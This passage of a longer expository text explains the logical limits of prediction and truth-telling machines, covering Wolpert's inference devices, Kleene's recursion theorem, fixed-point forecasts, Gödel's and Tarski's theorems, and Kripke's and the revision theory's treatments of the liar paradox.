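
| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A: yes, B: yes | A: no, B: no |
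| Row 2 | A: yes, B: no | A: no, B: yes |

In row 1, A's and B's conclusions always agree, so A correctly answers "Is B's conclusion 'yes'?" In row 2 they always differ, so A correctly answers "Is B's conclusion 'no'?" Device A therefore infers B. For B to infer A, the conclusions would have to agree throughout one column and differ throughout another. Every column crosses both rows, so no such columns exist and B cannot infer A.

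The same proof works for a grid of any size, because a row where the conclusions always agree cannot cross a column where they always differ. So in any group of distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others.

Two devices can infer each other if their setups are linked. For example, each infers the other if a cable puts both in setup 1 or both in setup 2, and their conclusions always agree in setup 1 and always differ in setup 2. Wolpert also defines strong inference, where a device must be able to force any chosen setup on the other while answering correctly about the other's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

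### Programs that contain their own description

In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own full text. A predictor can therefore have a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of models, each containing another, so self-prediction must fail for a different reason.

Kleene's recursion theorem concerns any program R that takes a text t and an input x. It states that there is a program e that does with x exactly what R does with the text of e and x. To construct e, we first write this program:

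```
A(w, x):
    t = the text "run w on (w, x)", with w filled in
    run R on (t, x)
```

Let e be the program "run A on (A, x)". When e runs, A receives its own text as w. It then builds the text t, which is "run A on (A, x)", the text of e. So A runs R on the text of e and on x, as required.

For example, if R counts the characters in t, e prints the length of its own text. If R calls a supposed halting decider on t and x and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts, the decider is wrong about e, which gives another proof of the halting theorem.

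A program can also run its own description, but this doesn't necessarily predict anything. If R begins by running t on x, then e begins by running e on x, which begins by running e on x again, so the program never finishes. This happens even if R is written to output the same result rather than the opposite.

The theorem is about a program's text, which stays the same while the program runs. The contents of a device's memory keep changing, and the device cannot store a complete, separate copy of them, because the copy alone would fill the memory.

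### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Some predictions remain correct after people react to them. If the wire made the lamp match the display, either "yes" or "no" would be right. Ismael makes a similar point about asking an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "yes", since either answer would be true.

Even when a lamp is wired to contradict the forecast, a correct forecast can exist if the predicted quantity varies continuously. Suppose the lamp has a dimmer, and its brightness in per cent is 100 minus the forecast. A forecast of 80 produces a brightness of 20, but a forecast of 50 produces a brightness of 50 and is therefore correct.

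In 1954, Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that public forecasts about society can be correct in this way. Let f be the published forecast and g(f) the result that follows, both from 0 to 100. If g has no jumps, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, satisfies g(f) = f. This is because g(f) − f is at least 0 when f is 0 and at most 0 when f is 100, so without jumps it must equal 0 somewhere.

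A candidate might get 56% of the vote if the published forecast is 50%, and lose half a point for each extra point in the forecast because some supporters decide they needn't vote. A forecast of f% would then produce a result of g(f) = 81 − f/2 percent, and the fixed point would be 54%.

| Published forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| 40% | 61% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 54% | 54% |
| 56% | 53% |
| 65% | 48.5% |

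Now suppose the pollster may publish only "will win" or "will lose", and voters react to these as they would to forecasts of 65% and 40%. After "will win", the candidate gets 48.5% and loses. After "will lose", the candidate gets 61% and wins. A published forecast of 54% is correct, however, and it implies that the candidate will win. The pollster can therefore predict the winner correctly by publishing a percentage, but not by publishing the winner alone.

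The fixed point guarantees only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the pollster has to know how voters will react. If their reaction has a jump, there may be no fixed point. For example, if the candidate got 47% after any forecast above 50% and 57% after any other, every forecast would be wrong. Bob in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* reacts to probabilities in this way, acting exactly when the predicted probability that he will act is below 50%. Every election has small jumps, because votes are whole numbers. But if voters change their minds one at a time as the forecast rises, some forecast will be correct to within a single vote.

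There can also be several fixed points, for example when voters prefer to join the side that is ahead. If forecasts of 45% and 55% would each come true once published, the pollster decides the election by choosing between them.

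## A machine that answers every question truthfully

A truth oracle is a machine that truthfully answers every yes-or-no question in a given language. Whether one can exist depends on the language. For some languages, an ordinary program is a truth oracle. No program is a truth oracle for arithmetic, although the idea of one involves no contradiction. A contradiction arises only when the language includes questions about the machine's own answers.

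### Languages with a complete program

One language for describing the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on has addition, "equals", "less than", "and", "not", "some" and "every", but no multiplication. It can still express doubling, because twice x is x + x. In 1929 the Polish mathematician Mojżesz Presburger proved that a program can answer every question in this language.

The program removes each "some" and "every" in turn. For example, it can remove "some" from the statement "some number x has its double strictly between a and b". If b is at least a + 3, then a + 1 and a + 2 both lie between a and b, and one of them is even. If b is a + 2, only a + 1 lies between them, so the statement is true exactly when a is odd. If b is smaller, no number lies between them. The statement is therefore equivalent to "b is at least a + 3, or b is a + 2 and a is odd", which doesn't mention x. Presburger showed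 that such a replacement always exists. "Every" needs no separate treatment, because "every x is F" means "no x is not F". In the end only claims about particular numbers remain, such as 7 < 3 + 5, which the program checks by calculation.

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski found a similar method for the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication. In a simple case from school algebra, some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0 exactly when b² is at least 4c. Tarski's method, published in 1948, covers every statement in the language and also Euclid's elementary geometry.

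The real numbers are easier than the whole numbers, even though they include them, because the language of real algebra has no way to single out the whole numbers. For example, it is easy to find positive real numbers x, y and z that satisfy x³ + y³ = z³, since x and y can be 1 and z the cube root of 2. Whether any positive whole numbers satisfy the same equation is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem.

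The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds that whole numbers with multiplication but no addition also have a complete theory, which Thoralf Skolem described in 1930. So either operation alone allows a complete theory, but incompleteness arises when a language about whole numbers has both.

### How arithmetic describes programs

With both addition and multiplication, the language can express that a program stops. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* uses the fact that, for any Turing machine and input, there is a formula using + and × that some number satisfies exactly when the machine accepts the input. That number encodes a complete run of the machine.

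A run is a finite list of snapshots, and each snapshot is a text, so a number can stand for it. Runs have different lengths, but a formula has a fixed number of variables. Gödel solved this problem with remainders. Dividing 611 by 7, 13 and 19 leaves the remainders 2, 0 and 3. The divisors are 6 + 1, 2 × 6 + 1 and 3 × 6 + 1, so the two numbers 611 and 6 encode the list 2, 0, 3. Every finite list, however long, has a pair of numbers that encodes it in this way. "Program p stops on x" then becomes "some pair of numbers encodes a run of p on x that ends in a stop".

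A program that answered every question of arithmetic would therefore decide halting, so no program does.

No machine can truthfully answer every question in even a small part of arithmetic, the part about whether polynomial equations have solutions in whole numbers. Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, recount how Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich showed that for every program and input there is a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. By 1960 Davis, Putnam and Robinson had proved this for equations that allow unknowns as exponents. To remove the unknown exponents, they needed a polynomial equation that captures a fast-growing sequence, and many mathematicians doubted that one existed. Matiyasevich found one for the Fibonacci numbers in 1970.

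Koymans and Pagano have since proved that the same question is undecidable in every infinite finitely generated ring, a number system built from finitely many elements by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Special kinds of equation may still be decidable. Mathematicians widely believe that a single program can settle every equation with only two unknowns.

### A program that searches for proofs

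The obvious way to build a machine that answers every question truthfully is to have it search for proofs. In *Infinity and the Mind*, Rucker (1982) imagines a Mathematical Truth Machine that starts from a complete set of axioms and lists every theorem, shortest proofs first. Anyone with a mathematical question would only have to wait for the answer to appear on the list.

To see why this fails, let F be the theory that the machine uses. Suppose that F proves only true statements and that, for every statement of arithmetic, it proves either the statement or its negation. Then, as Turing noted, we could settle every case by waiting, because either "p stops on x" or "p does not stop on x" would eventually appear on the list of F's theorems, and the one that appeared would be true. A program that waited for it would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such F. This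 is the simplest form of the first incompleteness theorem, which Gödel published in 1931.

The argument has three assumptions, and without any one of them the conclusion can fail:

- A program can recognise F's axioms. If we simply took all the true statements of arithmetic as axioms, F would be complete, but no program could tell what its axioms were.
- F's language can express halting. Presburger's and Tarski's languages cannot.
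- F proves only true statements. A theory that contradicts itself proves everything, including both answers to every question.

The last assumption is stronger than necessary. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, names a particular statement that F cannot prove, and assumes only that F is consistent and can verify any finite run of a program. Seven simple axioms about adding and multiplying, which logicians call Robinson arithmetic, are enough for such checks. The statement concerns this program:

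```
m(x):
    go through all proofs in F
    stop on finding a proof of "x does not stop on its own text"
```

If F proved that m does not stop on its own text, then m, run on that text, would find the proof and stop. F could verify that finite run, so it would also prove that m stops, which would make F inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, m runs forever on its own text, and F cannot prove that it does.

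F might still prove the false statement that m does stop. This need not lead to a contradiction, because m could in principle stop later, however long it has been running. So Avigad's statement does not show that every consistent theory is incomplete, which J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936 with a more elaborate statement. Aaronson (2011) gives a version that uses only programs in a blog post in *Archive for July, 2011*.

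Aaronson considers a guesser, a program that predicts whether another program will output "yes" or "no". If the other program runs forever, either guess counts as correct, but the guesser itself must always stop. No such guesser exists, because a program could output the opposite of what the guesser predicts it will output, much as q does to a halting decider. Since the guesser always stops, this program would stop too, and the guess about it would be wrong.

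If F were consistent and complete, we could use it to build a guesser. To predict p, we would search for a proof or a disproof of "p outputs 'yes'", one of which must exist because F is complete. We would guess "yes" if we found a proof and "no" if we found a disproof. If p outputs "yes", F can prove this by verifying the run, so a consistent F has no disproof. If p outputs "no", F can disprove the statement in the same way and so has no proof of it. The guess would therefore be right whenever p stops. Since there is no guesser, no consistent F of this kind is complete.

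Popular statements of the theorem often overstate it. Wolchover (2026) writes in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete, but Presburger's and Tarski's systems are complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any statement F cannot prove is provable in another theory, if only in one that has it as an axiom, so the theorem doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof. Adding the missing statement to F doesn't make F complete, though, because the enlarged theory has its own program m.

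Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent F with slightly more arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Such a theory can prove, by Avigad's reasoning, that if F is consistent, m does not stop on its own text. If it also proved that F is consistent, it would prove that m does not stop, which it cannot do. A proof-searching machine therefore cannot prove from its own axioms that its answers never conflict.

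### Tarski's theorem

A formula of arithmetic, like a program, is a finite description, but it can define things that no program can compute. For example, the encoding of runs shows that a formula can define which programs stop. However, Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can define which statements of arithmetic are true. Every statement is a text and so has a code number, but no formula True(x) holds for exactly the code numbers of the true statements.

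The proof relies on the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x), the lemma provides a statement D that is true exactly when A holds for D's own code number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* explains that D contains a calculation that produces this number. The number itself would be too long to fit in D.

Let sub(n) be the code number of the statement you get by writing the number n in place of x in the formula with code number n. A program can compute sub(n), so arithmetic can express it. Now let B(x) be the formula "A holds for sub(x)", and suppose its code number is 5,000. (Real code numbers are much longer.) Let D be the statement "A holds for sub(5,000)".

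To work out sub(5,000), we take the formula with code number 5,000, which is B(x), and replace x with 5,000. The result is "A holds for sub(5,000)", which is D. So sub(5,000) is D's code number, and D is true exactly when A holds for that number. Kleene's program that obtains its own text works in much the same way.

Tarski's theorem follows from the lemma. If the formula True(x) existed, we could apply the lemma to "not True(x)" and get a statement D that is true exactly when True does not hold for D's code number, which means exactly when D is not true. This is a contradiction, because D is a statement about whole numbers and must be either true or false. So no such formula exists.

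Unlike truth, provability in F can be expressed in arithmetic, because a program can check proofs. Applying the lemma to "F does not prove the statement with code number x" gives a statement that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proves only true statements, it cannot prove this one, which is therefore true. Logicians call it the Gödel sentence of F and often describe it as asserting its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking that literally, because the lemma guarantees only that the sentence and the claim that F does not prove it have the same truth value, not the same meaning. The entry also reports that Gödel first reached incompleteness by noticing that a system cannot define truth for its own language.

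### Beyond every halting oracle

A halting oracle could not answer every question of arithmetic either. It could settle questions that need only a single search, such as Goldbach's conjecture. But many statements mix "every" with "some", and Rucker (2006) points out in *Lazy Eight and the Turing Oracle* that these require searches within searches. Checking "for every x there is a y such that …" requires a new infinite search for each x. Rucker estimates the time needed as "infinity times infinity seconds".

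| Form of the statement | Example | An oracle that can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| some x … | p stops | the halting oracle |
| every x, some y … | above every number there are two primes that differ by 2 | the second oracle |
| some x, every y, some z … | p stops on all but finitely many inputs | the third oracle |

Each further switch between "some" and "every" in a statement of arithmetic can require an oracle one step higher on the ladder described earlier. Statements can have any finite number of switches, so no oracle on the ladder can answer every statement. A truth oracle for arithmetic would therefore be stronger than every oracle on the ladder.

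Such an oracle involves no contradiction, so only physics could rule it out. On the usual view, every statement of arithmetic is either true or false, regardless of what the oracle answers. The oracle would not conflict with Gödel's theorem or Tarski's, because it is neither a theory with recognisable axioms nor a formula of arithmetic.

### Questions about the machine

In Rucker's story, engineers extend the Mathematical Truth Machine with complete theories of physics, biology and psychology. In 2060, the addition of a theory of aesthetics turns it into the Universal Truth Machine. It does everything better than people can, and they have little left of their own except sport.

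Gödel then asks for the machine's program, which may be complicated but must be finite. He writes a sentence G, which reads roughly "The machine with this program will never output that G is true", and asks the machine whether G is true. If the machine output that G is true, G would be false, and the machine would have made a false statement. A machine that makes only true statements therefore never outputs that G is true. This makes G true, so the machine is not universal.

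For a machine that works by running a program, G is a claim about arithmetic. It is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers. (Rucker states this the other way round, but a solution would encode a run in which the machine outputs that G is true.)

Rucker's conclusion that there will always be room for creative people does not follow from the story. Like the mathematician in Lucas and Penrose's argument, Gödel has to assume that the machine is reliable, and a second machine given the same assumption could output G too. Gödel himself cannot truthfully assert the sentence "Gödel will never assert that this sentence is true".

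Rucker's argument uses the machine's program only to identify the machine. Pointing at the machine would also work, so the argument applies equally to a truth oracle without a program, perhaps one that draws on a black hole. This is clearer with a simpler question, close to the one in Wolpert's first theorem: "Will you answer 'no' to this question?"

| What the machine does | Does it answer "no"? | The true answer |
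|---|---|---|
| It answers "yes" | It does not | "no" |
| It answers "no" | It does | "yes" |
| It never answers | It does not | "no" |

If the machine answers yes or no, it is wrong, and if it stays silent, it fails to give the true answer. A bystander who has seen what the machine does can give the true answer in all three cases, which makes this question less puzzling than the liar sentence, "This sentence is false".

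Sharing the work between two machines does not help if each has to answer questions about the other. Suppose we ask machine A whether B will answer "yes", and ask B whether A will answer "no". If both answer truthfully, A's answer must be the same as B's, but B's must be the opposite of A's, which is impossible.

### A missing program and a missing function

The halting decider and the universal truth oracle are both impossible, but in different ways. For every program p and input x, either p halts on x or it doesn't, regardless of what any machine outputs. A well-defined function therefore gives the correct answer for each pair, but no program computes it.

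A universal truth oracle would have to compute a function that gives the true answer to every question, including "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If the function gives "yes", the true answer is "no", and vice versa. No such function exists, so no program or other device can compute it.

| Supposed machine | Does a function fit the description? | Can a program compute it? | Does logic allow some other device? |
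|---|---|---|---|
| Truth oracle for addition only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halting decider for ordinary programs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Truth oracle for arithmetic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Universal truth oracle | No | No | No |

Hehner's complaint that the specification of halting is inconsistent was mistaken, but the same complaint about a universal truth oracle is correct.

### Tarski's hierarchy of languages

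Tarski's remedy is never to let a language describe its own truth. The first language is arithmetic, and its truth oracle is O1. A second, stronger language contains arithmetic and can also express whether O1 answers "yes" to a given question. That language needs its own truth oracle, O2, which can be mentioned only in a third language, and so on. Nobody can ask O2 "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", because O2's language has no expression for O2. Questions about O2's answers belong to the third language, and O3 can answer them.

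A stronger language can also define truth for the language below it. "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true, and "every x is F" is true if F holds for each number. These rules define truth for long statements in terms of shorter ones. Arithmetic can define truth this way for statements with up to ten switches between "some" and "every", or any other fixed number, but not for all statements at once.

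The remedy works well for mathematical languages, where we can choose what the words refer to, but it is harder to apply to questions about the physical world. If O2 is a real machine that answers by lighting a green or red lamp, then "Will the red lamp be on at noon?" is a question about O2 even though it doesn't mention O2. Like the predictor of the contrary lamp, a truth oracle for physics would have to exclude every question that its answers could affect, or keep its answers sealed.

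The series also has no highest language, because even if we combine all its languages into one, truth for the combined language is definable only in a stronger one. So for every truth oracle, there are questions it cannot answer but a stronger oracle can.

### Whether there is a set of all truths

The philosopher Patrick Grim has argued that there is no set of all truths. Plantinga and Grim (1993) debate this in a series of letters, *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*. Grim uses the argument against omniscience, the property of knowing everything, but it applies to any complete collection of truths.

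Suppose there is a set T of all truths, and let t be one of them. For every subset S of T, there is a truth r(S) about whether t belongs to S, and different subsets give different truths. Let D be the set of all truths r(S) that do not belong to their own S. Then r(D) belongs to D exactly when it does not, which is a contradiction. So T cannot contain a separate truth for each of its subsets, which means T does not contain every truth after all. This argument applies Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members.

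Grim's argument adds no new limit for a machine that answers questions in a fixed language. The machine's questions are finite texts, and the true statements of arithmetic, for example, do form a set. Most sets S of such statements have no finite description, so the corresponding truths r(S) are not statements of the language. The argument is about truths in a wider sense, including those that no sentence expresses.

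Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, first replies that omniscience does not require a set of all truths. An omniscient being knows every true proposition, and we can speak of every proposition without forming a set of them. Grim answers by restating the argument in terms of properties and relations. Suppose that some property applies to all and only truths, and that a relation pairs each truth with a property. Now consider the property of being a truth to which its paired property does not apply. No truth can be paired with this property, so there are more properties than truths. But there is at least one truth about each property, so there cannot be more properties than truths.

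Plantinga then denies that this last diagonal property exists. When premises lead to a contradiction, he gives up the least certain one, and he is much less certain that this property exists than that every proposition is either true or not true. Grim objects that this does not give a general rule for deciding which diagonal properties to reject. Even if the phrase "a truth to which its paired property does not apply" fails to pick out a property, it still states a condition, and the argument works just as well with conditions.

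Plantinga's most interesting reply is that Grim's conclusion undermines itself. If Grim is right, no proposition is about all propositions. But that claim is itself a proposition about all propositions, so if it were true, it would not exist. An argument for it also needs at least one premise about all propositions, which would not exist either. Plantinga infers that no such argument can be sound. Lembke (2012) considers this reply decisive.

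Grim admires the reply and stops asserting the general conclusion. He says he can still take any particular proposition that someone believes is about all propositions and derive a contradiction from what that person accepts. Plantinga answers that even these arguments have premises that could exist only if some propositions were about all propositions.

Plantinga is right that Grim cannot state the conclusion as a general truth, but the contradiction remains. Someone who believes in both a totality of truths and all the diagonal properties has inconsistent beliefs, whoever points it out, and has to give up one or the other. Both men agree that strong intuitions conflict here and that either choice has drawbacks. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, tries to avoid the choice by arguing that "truth" and "proposition" do not pick out a proper kind of thing, so the lack of a set of truths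 does not count against omniscience.

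## Questions about truth that have no true answer

No machine can answer every question truthfully, because some questions about its own answers make both "yes" and "no" wrong. One example is "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Letting the machine answer "neither", meaning that a question has no true answer, doesn't help. This question always has a true answer, because the machine either answers "no" or it doesn't. If it answers "neither" or stays silent, the true answer is "no".

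Questions about truth itself may be different, because for some of them there seems to be no fact to report. "Neither" looks like a more promising answer to those questions.

### The liar and the truth-teller

The best-known case is "This sentence is false", which philosophers call the liar sentence. If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. A machine that has to call it true or false will be wrong either way, and so will a person.

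The liar has no consistent truth value, but we can call the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", either true or false without contradiction. Nothing in the world makes one of those answers right.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke showed in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) that the machine cannot recognise such sentences by their wording. In one of his examples, a man called Jones makes an ordinary political remark, that most of President Nixon's assertions about the Watergate scandal are false. Suppose that Nixon's assertions are half true and half false, apart from one more, that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and that Jones has said nothing else on the subject. If Jones's remark is true, Nixon's extra assertion is also true, so most of Nixon's assertions are not false and the remark is false. If the remark is false, the extra assertion is also false, so most of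 Nixon's assertions are false and the remark is true.

Kripke also retells an anecdote in which Bertrand Russell asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and Moore said no. Russell considered this the only falsehood Moore ever uttered. But if everything else Moore said was true, his reply was a liar sentence rather than a falsehood.

### Kripke's construction

According to the abstract of *Kripke on truth*, Kripke's paper has been the most influential publication on truth and paradox since Tarski's of 1935. It builds up the meaning of "true" in stages, starting from sentences that do not mention truth. Along the way, many sentences have parts that are still unsettled, so the construction needs rules for combining them. Kripke mainly uses the "strong" rules of Stephen Kleene:

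| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| true | unsettled | unsettled | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | unsettled | false | unsettled |
| unsettled | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |

The order of A and B makes no difference. "Not" turns true into false and false into true, and leaves an unsettled sentence unsettled. "Every" works like a long "and", so "every x is F" is false as soon as one x is not F, even if other cases are unsettled. "Some" works like a long "or".

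Kripke insists that "unsettled" is not a third truth value. Kleene's rules come from the study of functions that return no value for some inputs, and nobody regards the missing value as an extra number.

At stage 0, the words "true" and "false" do not yet apply to any sentence, so only sentences whose value does not depend on those words get a value. At stage 1, "true" applies to the sentences that came out true at stage 0, and "false" to those that came out false. We then evaluate every sentence again and use the results at stage 2, and so on.

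Suppose that John Dean, Nixon's White House lawyer, makes two statements about Watergate and Nixon makes one. The table tracks these statements and three other sentences, with a dash meaning "unsettled".

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean: "There was a burglary at the Watergate building." | true | true | true | true |
| Nixon: "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." | – | false | false | false |
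| Dean: "Everything Nixon says about Watergate is false." | – | – | true | true |
| "There was a burglary at the Watergate building, or the liar is true." | true | true | true | true |
| The liar | – | – | – | – |
| The truth-teller | – | – | – | – |

Nixon's statement becomes false at stage 1 because Dean's remark about the burglary is a counterexample, even though Dean's second statement is still unsettled. At stage 2, everything Nixon has said about Watergate is known to be false, so Dean's second statement is true. The liar and truth-teller sentences never get a truth value because each depends on its own value at the previous stage.

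Tarski's hierarchy of languages cannot handle this exchange. Each man means his statement to cover the other's, so each statement would have to belong to a higher language than the other. In Kripke's construction, the stage at which a sentence gets its value depends on what people have said.

Once a sentence becomes true or false at one stage, it keeps that value at every later stage. Under Kleene's rules, giving a value to an unsettled part never changes the value of a compound sentence that already has one.

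Some sentences take more than finitely many stages to settle. Take the series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", "'"Snow is white" is true' is true", and so on. Each member gets its value one stage after the previous one, so "Every sentence in this series is true" is still unsettled at every finite stage. Kripke adds a stage that collects the results of all the finite ones, where this sentence becomes true, and continues from there. Each stage that changes anything settles at least one more sentence, and this cannot go on forever, so eventually a stage changes nothing. Kripke calls the result a fixed point.

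At the fixed point, any sentence A and the sentence "A is true" are both true, both false or both unsettled. The language therefore contains a word for truth that applies to its own sentences. This is consistent with Tarski's theorem, which covers only languages in which every sentence is either true or false.

A sentence is grounded if it has a value at this fixed point. Informally, if we trace back what a grounded sentence depends on, we eventually reach sentences that don't mention truth.

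The construction also explains how the liar and the truth-teller differ, although both are ungrounded. If we declare the truth-teller true at stage 0, it stays true, and the stages lead to a different fixed point. We can also declare it false, and it stays false. The liar has no truth value at any fixed point, and Kripke calls only such sentences "paradoxical". A third kind of ungrounded sentence is "Either this sentence or its negation is true". It is true at some fixed points but false at none, because if it were false, its negation would be true, which would make the sentence true.

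### The paradox returns

A machine that followed Kripke's construction could answer "yes" or "no" to grounded questions and "neither" to the rest. But someone could ask it whether this statement is correct: "The true answer to this question is not 'yes'."

| Answer | What would follow if the answer were right |
|---|---|
| "yes" | The statement is correct, so the true answer is not "yes". |
| "no" | The statement is incorrect, so the true answer is "yes". |
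| "neither" | There is no true answer, so the true answer is not "yes". The statement is therefore correct, and the true answer is "yes". |

All three answers refute themselves. Written as a sentence, the question becomes the strengthened liar, "This sentence is not true". Gaifman (1992) considers it quite different from the ordinary liar, which we can resolve by accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false. We want to conclude that the strengthened liar is not true, but we seem unable to say so without repeating it or an equivalent sentence.

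Kripke's language avoids a contradiction because it can't express the conclusion that the liar is not true. The liar is unsettled, so "The liar is true" is unsettled, and by the rule for "not", so is "The liar is not true". A stronger "not", which made the negation of an unsettled sentence true, would express the conclusion, but the construction would then fail. A compound sentence could become true because one part was still unsettled, then change its value once that part became true.

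The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) points out another odd consequence. "The liar is not true" is the strengthened liar itself, so in Kripke's language it has the same status as "The liar is true". Similar reasoning shows that "The liar is neither true nor false" is equivalent to "The liar is both true and false". Both are unsettled, so the machine would have to answer "neither" when asked whether the liar is neither true nor false.

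Kripke admits that we can describe the liar's failure only in a richer language, and writes that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains. He also considers treating all unsettled sentences as not true. "The liar is not true" then comes out true. But this sentence is itself the strengthened liar, so the language's word "true" does not apply to it, even though it is true. To describe truth for the altered language, we need a second word for truth in a richer language.

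Other philosophers have added a word such as "determinately" to say that the liar is not determinately true. But the word also allows the sentence "This sentence is not determinately true", which raises the problem again. Hartry Field's theory has infinitely many such operators, each stronger than the last, rather than one that covers every case.

A machine that answers "yes", "no" or "neither" can exist without contradiction for a language that contains its own word for truth, but only if that language cannot express which questions get the answer "neither".

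### Recognising which questions have answers

A more modest machine would only report whether a sentence in Kripke's language, with arithmetic as its starting point, is grounded. But we could use it to answer every question of arithmetic. For any arithmetical statement A, we ask whether "A, or the liar is true" is grounded. If A is true, the whole sentence is true, so it is grounded. If A is false, the whole sentence is unsettled at every stage. The machine therefore reports "grounded" exactly when A is true.

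The modest machine is strictly more powerful than a truth oracle for arithmetic. Kripke showed that his language can define truth for arithmetic, the second language in Tarski's series, the third, and so on, so the same trick answers every question in the second language. No program that consults the truth oracle for arithmetic can do this. The second language can define whatever such a program decides, but by Tarski's theorem it cannot define truth for its own sentences.

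Trees of sentences show how difficult the sorting is. Kripke mentions an infinite sequence in which each sentence states that the next one is true. None of them gets a value. Now suppose that the sentences form a tree, possibly with infinitely many branches at each point, and that each sentence states that all those directly below it are true. A sentence with nothing below it is true at once. If every path down the tree ends, the values spread upward from the ends until the top sentence is true. If some path goes on forever, each sentence on it depends on the next and none of them gets a value, so the top sentence is ungrounded.

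To sort the sentences, the machine would therefore have to determine, for every tree that a program can generate, whether all its paths end. This question is about every possible infinite path, while statements of arithmetic refer only to individual numbers. Even a machine that knew the truth of every statement of arithmetic could not always answer the question.

The tree problem is as hard as any problem of the form "Does every set of whole numbers meet this arithmetical condition?" Logicians call it Π¹₁-complete. Speranski (2017), in *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth*, credits John Burgess's *The truth is never simple* (1986) with proving that the set of true sentences at Kripke's fixed point is exactly this hard. Kripke had already stated a closely related result without proof at the end of his paper. Speranski also shows that for any well-ordered series of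 stages a program can describe, some sentences get their values only after that series.

Under Kleene's "weak" rules, a compound sentence is unsettled whenever any part of it is, so "A, or the liar is true" never gets a value. Speranski reports that under these rules the difficulty depends on details such as how sentences are coded as numbers.

### Other answers to the liar

The philosopher Graham Priest holds that the liar sentence is both true and false, a view known as dialetheism. He therefore has to reject the standard rule that a contradiction implies everything. *Notes to Liar Paradox* (Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues, 2026) traces the resulting logic, which Priest's work later made popular, to a 1966 paper by Florencio Asenjo.

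On this view the machine needs two lamps, one for "yes" and one for "no", and it lights both for the liar. It can do the same for the strengthened liar, so it can describe both sentences. But it still can't truthfully answer some questions about its own lamps, such as "Will your 'yes' lamp stay dark?" If the lamp lights, the answer "yes" is false. If it stays dark, "yes" is the true answer and the machine has failed to give it. Few people would resolve this by accepting that the lamp is both lit and dark.

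Dialetheists also need a separate treatment of Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states is correct and its condition is met, so 1 = 0. This shows that if the sentence is true, 1 = 0, which is what the sentence states. So it is true, and 1 = 0. The argument doesn't use "not", and calling the sentence both true and false doesn't help, because its truth is enough to give 1 = 0. A dialetheist can block the argument by changing the rules for "if".

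Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap keep ordinary two-valued logic and treat truth as a circular concept. In their revision theory, one starts with any guess about which sentences are true, works out which would be true if the guess were right, and uses the result as the next guess. The first three sentences in the table below come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995), and the initial guess is that every sentence is false.

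| Sentence | Guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: "Q is true or R is true" | false | false | true | true | true |
| Q: "P is true" | false | false | false | true | true |
| R: "P is not true" | false | true | true | false | false |
| "This sentence is not true" | false | true | false | true | false |
| "This sentence is true" | false | false | false | false | false |

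In the revision theory, P, Q and R reach the same values from any starting guess. This agrees with ordinary reasoning. P is either true or not, so either Q or R is true, and therefore P is true. In Kripke's construction with Kleene's strong rules, all three remain unsettled because the value of each depends on the value of another. The revision theory gives the better answer for these sentences.

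Under the revision theory of truth, the strengthened liar switches between true and false forever, while the truth-teller keeps whatever value it starts with. So a machine based on this theory would report that any answer to the strengthened liar leads to its opposite, rather than answer "neither". That report describes our reasoning well, but it is about the revision process and doesn't answer the question. If questioners could also use the machine's own classifications, they could ask about "This sentence is not stably true". If the machine reported that this sentence is unstable, the sentence would seem to be true.

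The theory does not make the machine's task easier either. According to Kremer's summary, Burgess's survey covers sets of truths from both Kripke's approach and the revision theory. The simplest of these sets are about as complex as the tree problem, and the hardest require a further switch between "every set" and "some set".

Another approach holds that the liar sentence is grammatical but expresses no proposition, so the machine should reply that it has not been asked anything. This view can be tested on the sentence "This sentence does not express a true proposition". If that sentence expresses no proposition, then it does not express a true one, which seems to be what it states.

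Charles Parsons, Tyler Burge and Michael Glanzberg respond that the context changes during this reasoning. In Parsons and Glanzberg's version, the sentence at first expresses nothing. Once we notice this, we consider a wider range of propositions, and the same words then express a true one. The machine could first reply "You have not asked anything" and later answer "yes" to the same words without contradicting itself. However, this requires a good account of what changes the context, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contextualists must also restrict phrases such as "in every context". Otherwise someone could ask about a sentence that does not express a true proposition in any context.

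### The hardest logic puzzle ever

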